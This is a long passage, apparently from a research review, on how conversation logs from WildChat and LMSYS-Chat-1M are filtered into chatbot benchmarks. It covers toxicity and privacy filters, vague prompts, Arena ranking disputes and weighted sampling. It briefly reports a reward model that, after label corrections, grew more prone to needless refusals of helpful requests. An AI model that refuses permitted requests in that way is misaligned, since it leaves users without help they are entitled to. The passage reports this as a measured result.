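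Much of what these filters remove is fiction. About 62% of the flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M contain sexual content. In WildChat, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that most story requests are sexually explicit, involve characters from existing films, games or books, or both. Many of these requests come from the same few people. Story writing is the most common task in a random sample of WildChat, but explaining things is the most common when each IP address is counted only once.

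Filtering out harmful text can also remove violent fiction. Zheng and colleagues' examples of harmful text that OpenAI's tool missed include a horror scene in which a giant glove crushes a fugitive. A classifier that was better by their standard would flag this scene, and a filter based on it would remove many ordinary horror and crime stories. The remaining prompts couldn't be used to test whether a model writes such stories well.

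### Privacy redaction

Publishing real conversations can expose the people who wrote them. To find and redact personal information, WildChat's publishers used Microsoft's Presidio, their own search rules and manual corrections. For the larger release, they also used TruffleHog to scan for leaked secrets. Unlike the other checks, redaction usually changes a prompt instead of dropping it.

In LMSYS-Chat-1M, placeholders such as NAME_1 replace many names. A model can still answer some of these prompts. For example, one user asked for an essay on the invented languages of J.R.R. Tolkien and George R.R. Martin, and a model could answer without the authors' names because the prompt mentions their books. But a model can't write a short biography of NAME_1 without knowing who that is. Asking is a sensible reply, yet a judge may mark the model down for not completing the task. A placeholder may also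 reveal to the model that the prompt comes from a dataset.

*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) gives some idea of how often such details matter. It sorts the personal details in WildChat prompts into those that a user could leave out, those that a vaguer description could replace, and those that have to stay. For one of the models tested, the results include:

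| Detail | Number | Can go | Can be vaguer | Must stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 152 | 88.8% | 3.9% | 7.2% |
| Places | 237 | 84.4% | 6.8% | 8.9% |
| Times | 149 | 85.2% | 8.1% | 6.7% |
| Ages | 22 | 63.6% | 18.2% | 18.2% |

About 86% of the 804 details could be removed without affecting the answer, but removing the rest would affect it. These prompts came from WildChat, where Presidio had already removed some details, so removing every detail from the original prompts may have affected the answers more.

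Even so, a lot of personal information remains. Mireshghallah and colleagues ran a second detector, from Microsoft's Azure service, on a sample of 5,000 English WildChat conversations. It found personal information in more than 70% of the queries. Translation requests were a common source because people paste in their letters and emails; 48% of these requests contained personal information. Presidio works from fixed rules and often misses details in an unusual format.

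The 70% figure overstates the danger, since most of the detections are names of people and organizations, and many of those people are celebrities or fictional characters. The detector also mistook code such as "object.id" for web addresses. Everything it flagged as an international bank account number was something else, mostly access keys for online services, which are also private. Mireshghallah and colleagues dropped the passport category because it had so many errors, although one of the passport numbers was real.

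Stories are especially difficult because they are full of names, ages and places, and a detector can't distinguish an invented character called "James" from the user's neighbour. Redacting every name spoils harmless fiction, but ignoring names in stories may expose real people. The detector will also miss sensitive facts that don't identify anyone by themselves, such as drug use or sexual preferences. Almost 15% of the queries mentioned a subject like this.

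The table lists the typical errors of each rule when the aim is to test general ability:

| Rule | Target | Typical false removal | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | Greetings and fragments | A short but useful question | A long copied template |
| Maximum length | Pasted text and automated requests | A request to check a long letter | A short automated request |
| English only | Prompts that the researchers can't assess | An English prompt with a French name | A short foreign message with an English label |
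| Keyword list | Prompts outside the chosen topics | A science question without a listed word | An unrelated use of "plot" or "cell" |
| Toxicity classifier | Sexual, hateful or violent text | A horror or crime story | A coded insult |
| Search for known jailbreaks | Copied jailbreak templates | A question about how the template works | A translated or rewritten version |
| Privacy redaction | Details that identify someone | The name of a public figure or a character | An address in an unusual format |

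## Whether vague and disjointed requests are defects

Zhao and colleagues read examples from WildChat and concluded that prompts "often lack explicitness", so the chatbot needs more than one exchange to help. One user, for example, typed "make a ceer model paragraph" about preserving "africa's national rainforest". The researchers also found that users often change topic and mix languages. One user asked "is lao sao zi a compliment in chinese?" and then asked for the equation of a circle in general form. Another asked in Chinese how to write a paper's introduction, with only the word "introduction" in English.

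A filter could remove all three requests, but they have little in common. "Ceer" is probably a format schools teach for writing arguments, and Africa has no single national rainforest, so a model has to guess what the student needs. The question about the circle is clear regardless of what came before it, and the question in Chinese is also clear.

Some requests have no recoverable meaning, such as a few lines of a film script with no question. Others have several reasonable meanings. The user who wrote about buying a car that hasn't run since 1975 may have wanted to know what to pay, how to get it running or what paperwork to expect. A conversation can also move to a new subject even when every message in it is clear.

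Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, had GPT-4o label 3,580 queries from five test sets, 2,500 of them from Chatbot Arena. A query could have more than one label.

| Label | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | "What is the best team in the league?" | 18.3% |
| Ambiguous | "What is a transformer?" | 1.9% |
| Subjective | "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?" | 18.7% |
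| Open-ended | "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" | 76.2% |
| Closed-ended | "What is the capital of France?" | 27.5% |

Strictly ambiguous queries are rare. Far more often, the user leaves out a necessary detail or asks something that depends on taste.

### Graders have to guess too

The main argument for removing vague requests is that nobody can grade the answers reliably, because the score depends partly on whom the grader imagines asking. A chatbot asked "Is coffee good for you?" might list antioxidants and mental alertness. A grader who pictures a healthy adult may rate that answer higher than one who pictures somebody with high blood pressure would.

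Malaviya and colleagues had three people compare two models' answers to each of 100 underspecified queries, and did this for three pairs of models. On average, between 66% and 71% of graders sided with the majority, depending on the pair. If the three graders had each chosen one of the two answers or a tie at random, the expected figure would be 63%. Language models did no better as judges, with 64% to 73% agreement.

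BenchBuilder's specificity criterion counts against vague prompts. WildBench's checklists give every judge the same interpretation of a prompt, so judges can agree even when that interpretation is wrong.

### Judging a prompt by its answers

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, look for bad prompts by examining the answers. They reason that an unclear prompt will produce some poor answers, and that the answers will vary because the model has to fill the gaps differently each time. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences or RIP, selects prompts for training. In the main experiment on WildChat, it works as follows:

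1. Have a model answer each prompt 64 times.
2. Score the answers with a reward model, which predicts how much people would like them.
3. Take the best and worst answers. Training will later teach the model to prefer the best one.
4. Keep the prompt only if its worst answer is longer than the median worst answer and scores above the median, and if the gap between its best and worst scores is below the median.

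This reduced 20,000 WildChat prompts to 4,538. The table compares Llama 3.1 8B when trained on those 4,538 prompts, on all 20,000, and on prompts that a larger Llama model selected by reading only the prompts.

| Training prompts | Number | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Larger model's yes-or-no verdict | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
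| Larger model's rating from 0 to 5 | 15,963 | 47.4 | 40.7 | 45.2 |
| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

Filtering with RIP is clearly better than not filtering, and with Llama 3.3 70B it raised the Arena-Hard score from 70.5 to 82.9. Its advantage over filtering by reading the prompts is large only on AlpacaEval. Arena-Hard contains few vague prompts, so it is a poor test of whether training without them makes a model worse at handling them.

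For evaluation, it matters more which prompts RIP removes. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B both rated 22.9% of the original prompts as low-quality, compared with 8.9% of those that RIP kept. If these shares apply to all 20,000 prompts, RIP removed about 4,180 of the 4,580 low-quality prompts, or 91%. But it removed 15,462 prompts in total, so only 27% of those it removed were low-quality. Removing the same number at random would have given 23%.

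Some of the other discarded prompts were unsafe. At least one model had refused 12.3% of the original prompts on safety grounds, and RIP removed practically all of these. But at least 57% of the discarded prompts were neither low-quality nor unsafe.

One reason is the length rule, which required the worst answer to have at least 1,878 characters, or roughly 300 words. A question with a correct one-sentence answer would almost certainly fail. A prompt could also fail because one of the 64 replies was a short, sensible request for clarification.

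The rule about the gap between answers' scores mostly affects coding and other technical questions. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that these are "not necessarily low-quality", but suspect that they are less useful for training. Answers to these questions may vary because the user left out details, or because the problem is hard and the model solves it only some of the time. An evaluator would want to keep the hard problems. Variation between answers is therefore a fairly weak sign of a bad prompt. Filtering by the gap alone lowered the share of low-quality prompts only to 17.7%, while filtering by the worst answer's score lowered it to 10.4%.

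### Adding the missing context

The argument for keeping vague requests is that people send them all the time, and a good chatbot should either ask what they mean or guess well. Suppose a request has several possible meanings. Let $p_m$ be the probability of meaning $m$, and $u(a,m)$ the value of answer $a$ to someone who meant $m$. Answering immediately is worth at most

$$\max_a \sum_m p_m\,u(a,m)$$

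while asking first, at a cost $c$ in the user's time, is worth

$$\sum_m p_m \max_a u(a,m) - c$$

Suppose 70% of people who ask what a transformer is mean the neural network and 30% mean the electrical device. The right explanation is worth 10 points, the wrong one 0, and a reply that briefly covers both is worth 8. Guessing the neural network is worth 7 points on average, so covering both is better. Asking which one the person means is better still if the inconvenience of the extra exchange takes away less than 2 points. But a test that grades a single reply may give a clarifying question no credit, because it doesn't explain anything.

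Malaviya and colleagues kept the vague queries and supplied the missing details. Three language models agreed that 1,881 of the 3,580 queries needed more context. The models generated about nine follow-up questions per query, with possible answers to each. One question was whether the person asking about coffee has hypertension. People who checked a sample considered about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the sets of answers realistic.

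The researchers then compared models in three ways: without the context, with the context shown only to the graders, and with the context shown to both the graders and the models. The table gives the results for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| Graders | Who saw the context | GPT-4o won | Gemini won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Nobody | 40.2% | 48.8% | 11.0% |
| People | Graders | 40.9% | 50.5% | 8.6% |
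| People | Graders and models | 52.7% | 33.0% | 14.3% |
| LLM judges | Nobody | 39.1% | 53.0% | 7.9% |
| LLM judges | Graders | 53.7% | 46.0% | 0.3% |
| LLM judges | Graders and models | 68.1% | 31.8% | 0.2% |

Gemini won without context, but GPT-4o won when both the models and the judges had it, according to both people and LLM judges. The human result is less certain than it looks, because Gemini's lead without context could easily be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with 40 wins for Gemini and 33 for GPT-4o without context, and 30 for Gemini and 48 for GPT-4o when both the models and the judges had it.

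Showing the context to human graders, but not to the models answering the prompts, did not change the winner in any of the three pairs of models. Showing it to LLM judges instead changed the winner in all three, although one pair had been practically tied. The answers were the same, so the LLM judges' earlier verdicts must have depended heavily on what they assumed about the user. This supports the objection that scores on vague prompts reflect the judge's guess about the user.

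The change was larger when the models saw the context as well, but a model that knows the user has hypertension no longer has to guess, so that comparison measures how well it follows stated needs. That is a useful skill, but a high score doesn't show that the model would have asked about hypertension if it hadn't been told.

When both graders and models had context, agreement among the human graders rose somewhat, to between 74% and 76%, though only one of the three increases was statistically significant. Graders also cited style or length as a reason 5 to 7 percentage points less often.

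Vague requests can also reveal which users a model's default answers suit best. Malaviya and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate how well GPT-4o's ordinary answers would suit different people, and the ratings were higher for Western users and those with higher incomes. Human ratings correlated only weakly with Gemini's on income (0.28), so this finding is tentative. But a benchmark without vague requests couldn't test for such a bias.

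### Failures that users don't mention

*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* suggests that users usually don't complain when a chatbot misunderstands them, so researchers can't rely on complaints to find its bad guesses in the logs. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the study's 100,000 WildChat conversations and found a failure in 62,557 of them. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. In 12% the failure was visible, and the rest were mixed.

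One common type is the "silent mismatch", in which the chatbot's reply serves a different goal from the user's but is plausible enough that the user doesn't object. It was especially associated with creative writing. The most common type is the "walkaway", in which the conversation stops.

The 79% figure should be read with caution because 63% of the conversations had only one user message, which left those users no opportunity to complain. In longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%, which is still high.

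The labels are also less certain than they seem. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed 94% of the time on whether and how a conversation had failed when both worked from the same short report of signals that language models had found in it, and 86% of the time when they read the conversation directly. No user confirmed what they had wanted, so the annotator had to guess that too.

The researchers had four newer models answer 2,000 prompts from one-message conversations, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still guessed instead of asking for clarification in 21.7% of cases, down from 39.5% for the original replies. Since fewer than 10% of its replies failed, the annotator must have judged more than half of those guesses good enough. However, the study excluded requests too ambiguous to classify, so newer models may do worse on vague requests in general.

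In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify users' reactions in 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. Of these messages, 82% contained neither approval nor criticism, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

Some of the complaints were also unfair, because users objected when the chatbot had correctly refused a harmful request. Peng and colleagues found 572 such cases while preparing about 186,000 examples for training a reward model. Correcting these few hundred labels evidently shifted a small version of their model toward refusal. It preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without the correction, but its preference for a helpful answer over a needless refusal fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

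A user's reaction also concerns the logged reply, so it can't directly grade a new model's answer, but it may still show what a vague request meant. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* classified 26.5% of all WildChat user messages as new attempts with feedback, in which users refined or clarified what they had asked for. An evaluator could give these clarifications to the judge as context. They would be more trustworthy than details invented by a language model.

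### Conversations that change subject

Peng and colleagues checked 200 follow-up messages by hand and found that about 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous reply. If that holds for the whole sample, new requests make up about 70% of follow-ups. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* implies about 55%, counting major rewrites of the original request as new requests. Both figures suggest that changing the subject is normal. Longer conversations seem to stay on one task more, since 83% of user messages after the fifth turn were new attempts at an earlier request, with feedback.

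Researchers who need a coherent task sometimes trim conversations by hand. For *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), Liu, Yun and colleagues combined WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, kept English conversations with at least five turns, and grouped them by topic. They read the conversations and selected those with at least four turns on a single task. If someone planned a trip to New York for four turns and then changed the subject, the researchers kept only the first four turns. This left about 1,000 conversations in 16 areas, from cybersecurity to song writing.

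Trimming changes of subject from the real conversations suited a study of whether language models can imitate users working on a task. GPT-4o-mini, told to act as a human user, wrote 418 words per conversation, compared with 150 for real users. It also made fewer mistakes and gave far more praise. The full difference is probably larger, because the real conversations had been trimmed. When such conversations are used to test a chatbot, trimming removes a chance to see whether it notices that the user has moved on. WildBench's five-turn limit automatically removes some of the same material.

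Keeping the whole conversation creates another problem, because the history contains an old model's replies. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues had four models continue 350 real conversations, each with five to ten exchanges. They shortened the history in various ways and had GPT-5 compare the resulting replies with replies based on the full history.

Replacing each old reply with a one-sentence summary left quality about the same or better for three of the four models, and all four stayed on topic about as well or better. Keeping only the previous exchange was also often enough. Removing the whole history made replies much worse, even though 36.4% of the later user messages were self-contained.

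Old replies can also cause errors. In one conversation, the user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model copied a UMAP setting into the new code and introduced a bug when it was given the old reply, but wrote correct code without it. A language model identified this kind of carry-over in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%).

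When the researchers replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length, every case they retested disappeared. This suggests that length alone wasn't the cause, although the replacement also removed any earlier mistakes the model could have repeated. Some cases would probably also have disappeared if the model had tried again.

When a new model is tested late in an old conversation, its score depends partly on how well it resists GPT-3.5's or GPT-4's mistakes, whereas in real use it would be dealing with its own. If the user's message makes sense on its own, the evaluator can avoid this problem by using the message as a separate prompt, which also makes a change of subject harmless. Other messages make no sense without the old reply. One WildChat user asked for citations and then complained, "The second one is not working." A new model can't respond sensibly without seeing that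 citation, even though it might never have suggested it.

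## Whether a filtered benchmark still describes ordinary use

A test of demanding prompts can identify the better of two models with far fewer comparisons than a random sample would need, but that model may be better only at demanding prompts. An invented example illustrates how large both effects can be.

### The tradeoff in numbers

Suppose that hard prompts are 18% of a chatbot's traffic, which is about the share of Arena prompts that reach BenchBuilder's cut-off. Model A beats model B on 65% of the hard prompts, and each model wins half of the rest. A's win rate over all traffic is

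$$0.18 \times 65\% + 0.82 \times 50\% = 52.7\%$$

The result of one comparison has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the standard error after $n$ comparisons is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. If A's lead over 50% has to equal two standard errors, the evaluator needs $(1/0.15)^2 \approx 44$ hard prompts or $(1/0.027)^2 \approx 1{,}370$ random ones. The random sample would contain about 247 hard prompts, more than five times as many as the evaluator needed, and the other 1,123 would add only chance variation. (These are minimum sizes. About half of such tests would still miss the lead through bad luck, and an 80% chance of finding it takes roughly twice as many prompts.)

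For someone who only wants to know which model is better, the filter cuts the cost by about 97%. But A's win rate on the filtered test is 65%, while people using the chatbot would prefer A's answer only 52.7% of the time. A company that paid much more for A because of the 65% would probably be disappointed.

Now suppose that A wins 60% of the hard prompts and 45% of the rest. A hundred hard prompts are enough to show that A leads on the filtered test. Over all traffic, however, A wins only

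$$0.18 \times 60\% + 0.82 \times 45\% = 47.7\%$$

so most users would be better off with B. Adding more hard prompts would only make the evaluator more confident in A. A is the better choice only for someone whose prompts are hard more than a third of the time.

In May 2024, LMSYS introduced a separate Arena ranking for hard prompts. Llama 3 8B had been performing about as well as an early version of GPT-4 on Arena's English prompts, but it fell well behind on the hard ones. Arena-Hard, which uses the same version of GPT-4 as its baseline, gives Llama 3 8B a win rate of 20.6%. Anyone who took that as a description of ordinary use would expect Llama 3 8B to lose about four comparisons in five, but Arena's voters rated the two models about equal on English prompts. Some of the gap may come from Arena-Hard's use of an LLM judge instead of human voters.

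*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tested how far changing only the mix of prompts can move a model in an Arena-style ranking. The researchers added up to 10,000 prompts of one kind, about 10% of the total. Extra Hungarian prompts lifted one model, Reka Core, from 33rd place to 18th. When they instead grouped the prompts by complexity, creativity, domain knowledge and mathematics, some models rose by as many as 14 places. They searched for the kind of prompt that helped each model most, so an ordinary change in the mix would usually matter less.

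### What agreement with Chatbot Arena proves

The main evidence for strict filtering is that filtered benchmarks rank models much as Arena's voters do. Li and colleagues found that rankings based on random Arena prompts matched Arena's ranking less closely than rankings based on filtered ones. This seems odd, because the random prompts came from the same website as the votes.

Chance partly explains why the filtered test matches Arena's ranking more reliably than a random sample does. In the example where A wins 52.7% of all comparisons, a test with 500 random prompts has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so B will come out ahead about 11% of the time. With 500 hard prompts, A wins 65%, a lead of about seven standard errors, so B will almost never come out ahead. Arena's ranking uses more than a million votes and probably has the order right, so the filtered test is more likely to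 match it, even though 65% is a much worse estimate of A's overall win rate than the random sample would give.

Chance doesn't easily explain why random WildChat prompts confidently put several pairs of models in the opposite order, but a biased judge could. Suppose that the judge slightly prefers B's style and chooses B on 55% of the ordinary prompts, where people would be evenly split. A's measured win rate falls to

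$$0.18 \times 65\% + 0.82 \times 45\% = 48.6\%$$

With 10,000 random prompts, the evaluator would confidently pick the wrong model. On hard prompts, the same five-point bias would still leave A clearly ahead, with 60%. A biased judge does less harm on hard prompts because the real difference between the models is larger.

Neither explanation requires the filtered prompts to resemble what people normally ask. Confidence agreement depends only on the order of the models, so a mathematics exam that ranked them the same way would score just as well.

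Li and colleagues also compared Arena-Hard with Arena's ranking for hard English prompts. Confidence agreement rose from 90.9% to 98.6%, and the rank correlation rose from 93.2% to 96.7%. LMSYS chose those hard prompts by criteria much like BenchBuilder's, including domain knowledge, complexity and problem-solving. We would expect the higher agreement if Arena-Hard measures how well models handle hard prompts. The benchmark is therefore a good substitute for votes on such prompts, and a somewhat worse one for votes on everything else.

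Agreement with Arena's ranking also depends on which models are compared. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 newer models on the second version of Arena-Hard, using each in turn as the baseline. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average tau was 0.48, so about 74% of pairs were in the same order. The original Arena-Hard had a tau of 0.80 with its 20 models, or 90% of pairs in the same order.

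The judge often disagreed with Arena's voters, and the use of a single baseline model was probably not the main reason. When the same judge compared every model with every other, the resulting ranking had an average tau of 0.90 with the baseline rankings, so the judge was fairly consistent with itself. The test can't show how much of the disagreement with voters comes from the judge and how much from the choice of prompts.

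### Doubts about Arena's ranking

The best-known criticism of Arena's ranking is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which examined about two million votes and found that a few companies tested many unreleased models on Arena and published only the best score. Meta, for example, tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Because each score is uncertain, the highest of several will usually be too high, even if the versions are equally good.

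Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same model to Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap and the difference was due to chance, but a company that can keep the higher score still benefits from that chance.

The two sides disagree more about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues' simulations don't help much, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread between versions arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which disappears as new votes come in. An 11-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 51.6%. This hardly matters for most comparisons, but the top models from four companies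 spanned a range of 22 points in March 2026.

Like Arena, several of the researchers have an interest in the outcome, because they work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. Arena accepted some of the criticism and said it would mark retired models more clearly and label some scores as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. It had also tightened its rules after the release of Llama 4. According to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025), Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

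Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on Arena data helps. They trained three versions of a small model, with the same amount of training but different shares of Arena data:

| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues found that the model's Arena-Hard score rose while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed flat. They take this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model learned to do well on Arena's prompts without getting better in general. But MMLU is a weak check, because a model can give better chat answers without scoring higher on a multiple-choice test. A benchmark built from another chatbot's conversations would have been more informative.

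Arena replied that Arena-Hard, which uses 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, "is not representative of Chatbot Arena". Its own researchers had earlier promoted the benchmark's close agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings. Both claims can be true, because two tests can rank models similarly even if a particular kind of training raises scores on one much more than on the other.

Arena's prompts also change over time. Singh and colleagues found that the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A model that Arena retired in 2023 keeps a score based on the earlier mix. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through a change in the mix altered the ranking of the other three. Arena also limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes many long documents.

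Arena also filters the votes behind its overall ranking by limiting repeated prompts. This limit removes about 7% of the 1.8 million votes in a public file from August 2024 that *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) describes.

Careless voting may also distort the rankings. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of the votes in a set of 55,000 with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five and one stayed where it was. All three were fairly weak models with few votes, and nobody knows how many real voters choose carelessly.

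Careful people disagree too. Zhao, Rush and Goyal asked four computer science students to compare essays on open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from -12 to 27, depending on the models and the aspect of the essay. A site therefore can't simply remove voters who disagree with the majority, because on such questions a thoughtful vote may look the same as a random one.

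Surge AI, which sells data labelled by people, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that voters reward impressive formatting over correct answers. Surge AI benefits if customers distrust free votes, and its own reviewers may be wrong. If it is right about formatting, though, a benchmark's rankings could closely match Arena's partly because the benchmark's judge also rewards formatting over correct answers.

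Some studies have estimated how few votes could change Arena's ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) finds that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the order at the top if they are the most influential ones. Removing the same number at random would usually have no effect. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that an attacker would need a few thousand dishonest votes to move a model up or down. Arena said in a note in the paper that it knew of no such attempts. Most of these problems affect models with similar scores, so agreement with Arena is good evidence that a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, but much weaker evidence that it orders the top few correctly.

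### Models that choose the prompts

GPT-4-Turbo both selected the prompts for Arena-Hard and judged the answers. It could therefore favour OpenAI's models by choosing prompts that suit them or by rating their answers more highly.

Some evidence suggests that the judging is biased. Li and colleagues compared the judge's ranking with people's votes on hard prompts. On average, the judge ranked five GPT models 0.6 places higher than people did and four Claude models one place lower. (Li and colleagues give the average for Claude as 0.8, but the four changes they list average exactly one.) When they combined the verdicts of GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the GPT models ranked an average of 0.4 places lower than in people's votes, and the Claude models half a place higher. With so few models, these differences could partly be due to chance.

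Using GPT-4-Turbo to select the prompts is unlikely to have biased the benchmark heavily towards GPT models. The best evidence is a comparison in which Llama 3 70B selected the prompts instead. On ten models, the two resulting benchmarks had the same rank correlation with Arena, 96.4%, and similar confidence agreement, 86.0% for Llama's selection and 88.4% for GPT-4-Turbo's. But both models used the same seven criteria, and Li and colleagues report only the overall agreement, so a small advantage for Llama models on Llama's selection could have gone unnoticed.

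A better test would have models from several companies each select a set of prompts, and have people judge answers to all the sets. If each company's models did better on the prompts its own model had chosen, the selection would be biased. Using people as judges would separate this selection bias from any bias in the grading.

A model used to filter prompts may also reject ones that expose its own weaknesses. For example, a model would probably rate counting the r's in "strawberry" as easy, yet most models used to get it wrong. Removing such prompts raises the score of every model with the same weakness. WildBench reduces this risk by using three models as raters, but that doesn't help when all three make the same mistake. An evaluator could check for this by keeping a random sample of the rejected prompts and testing whether models do equally well on them.

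### Sampling hard prompts more heavily and weighting the results

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between a random sample and a test with only hard prompts. A third option is stratified sampling, which means drawing a chosen number of prompts from each group and correcting with weights, as Williams and colleagues suggest for risky conversations. If $w_k$ is group $k$'s share of real traffic and $\hat p_k$ is A's win rate in that group, the overall estimate and its standard error are

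$$\hat p = \sum_k w_k \hat p_k \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{w_k^2 s_k^2}{n_k}}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of prompts from the group and $s_k$ is the standard deviation of a single result.

In the example where A wins 65% of hard prompts and half of the rest, suppose the evaluator makes half of the test hard. The plain average would be 57.5%, which is too high. Weighting each hard prompt by 0.18/0.5 = 0.36 and each other prompt by 0.82/0.5 = 1.64 brings the estimate back to 52.7%. If A instead won 60% of hard prompts and 45% of the rest, the plain average of 52.5% would wrongly put A ahead, since the weighted average is 47.7%.

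The table compares three tests of 1,370 prompts. The standard errors are in percentage points.

| Test | Hard prompts | Standard error on hard prompts | Standard error over all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 247 | 3.2 | 1.35 |
| Half hard, with weights | 685 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Only hard | 1,370 | 1.35 | no estimate possible |

The weighted test measures A's advantage on hard prompts much more precisely than the random test does, but it measures A's overall lead of 2.7 points slightly less precisely. It would need about 1,930 prompts to show that overall lead, compared with about 1,370 for the random test, because extra hard prompts don't reduce the uncertainty about the other 82% of traffic.

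Neyman allocation gives the most efficient test for an overall estimate. It makes the number of prompts from each group proportional to $w_k s_k$, the group's share of use times the standard deviation of its results. If results vary equally in both groups, hard prompts make up 18% of the test, the same as in a random sample. Sampling hard prompts more heavily is more efficient when results on ordinary prompts vary less, for instance because many are ties. Suppose that ties count as half a win and that 80% of ordinary prompts end in one, with the remaining wins split evenly. The most efficient test is then about 32% hard prompts and needs about 400 prompts in total, compared with 470 for a random sample of the same precision. With 95% ties, it needs about 170 prompts, compared with 300.

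*Certified Corruption Budgets* describes a file of Arena votes in which 35.7% were ties. Zhao, Rush and Goyal argue that if the best models really perform equally well on many ordinary requests, the ranking should reflect this. They suggest giving more weight to informative prompts in the overall score. That would help tell models apart, but unless the evaluator corrected for the weighting, it would also exaggerate the difference users would notice.

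Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, have tried a version of this on standard benchmarks:

1. A smaller model answers every question ten times.
2. The researchers sort the questions into five groups by how much the ten answers differ in meaning.
3. They draw more questions from the groups where they expect the larger model's results to vary most.
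4. They grade the larger model's answers to those questions and weight the results by the size of each group.

On average, this method needed 22.9% fewer graded answers than random sampling for the same precision. A constant in the formula prevents any group from being sampled at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another. Giving each question its own weight did no better than random sampling. When the smaller model was confident about a question that was difficult for the larger one, that question was unlikely to be drawn but received a very large weight if it was, a problem that broad groups avoid. The benchmarks all had definite answers, so the savings might be different for chatbot conversations.

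Researchers have used similar weights for other purposes. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrites test questions in different people's styles. It found that rewriting could fail more often for hard questions, so it sorted the originals into ten difficulty groups and used weights to restore each group's original share. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) uses weights to predict a model's score on one set of prompts from its results on another. It treats extreme weights as a sign that the original set is too narrow, and recommends adding more varied prompts. A benchmark that has discarded every easy prompt is too narrow in this way.

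Publishing a separate ranking for each kind of prompt lets readers decide how much weight to give each kind. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists separate rankings for text, search, web development and agents in October 2026. Rankings based on fewer votes are less certain, however. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) ranks ten models on different kinds of prompt and finds that many apparent differences could be due to chance. But one model rose from third place to a statistically clear first on highly specific prompts, so some differences between categories are real.

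Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* that requests about SQL, a database language, make up 0.6% of Arena's prompts. They estimate that a stable ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so Arena would have to collect between 500,000 and 830,000 votes to get that many about SQL.

Their alternative is to train a language model to predict a ranking for any single prompt. It learns from up to 1.5 million Arena votes and gives each of 130 models a score $\theta(z)$ for prompt $z$. The predicted probability that A beats B is $\sigma(\theta_A(z) - \theta_B(z))$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. For a collection of $n$ prompts, the predicted win rate is

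$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\left(\theta_A(z_i) - \theta_B(z_i)\right)$$

A company could put its own users' prompts, including the easy ones, into this formula without asking anyone to vote on them. In tests on Chinese and mathematics prompts, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to get close to the ranking from real votes.

Frick and colleagues also used the predictions to send each Arena prompt to the model that seemed best for it. This system scored 1,389, compared with 1,364 for the best single model available to it. All four sizes of the predictor they tried beat that model, so the gain didn't come just from picking the luckiest version. Choosing a model for each prompt could help only because no single model was best at everything.

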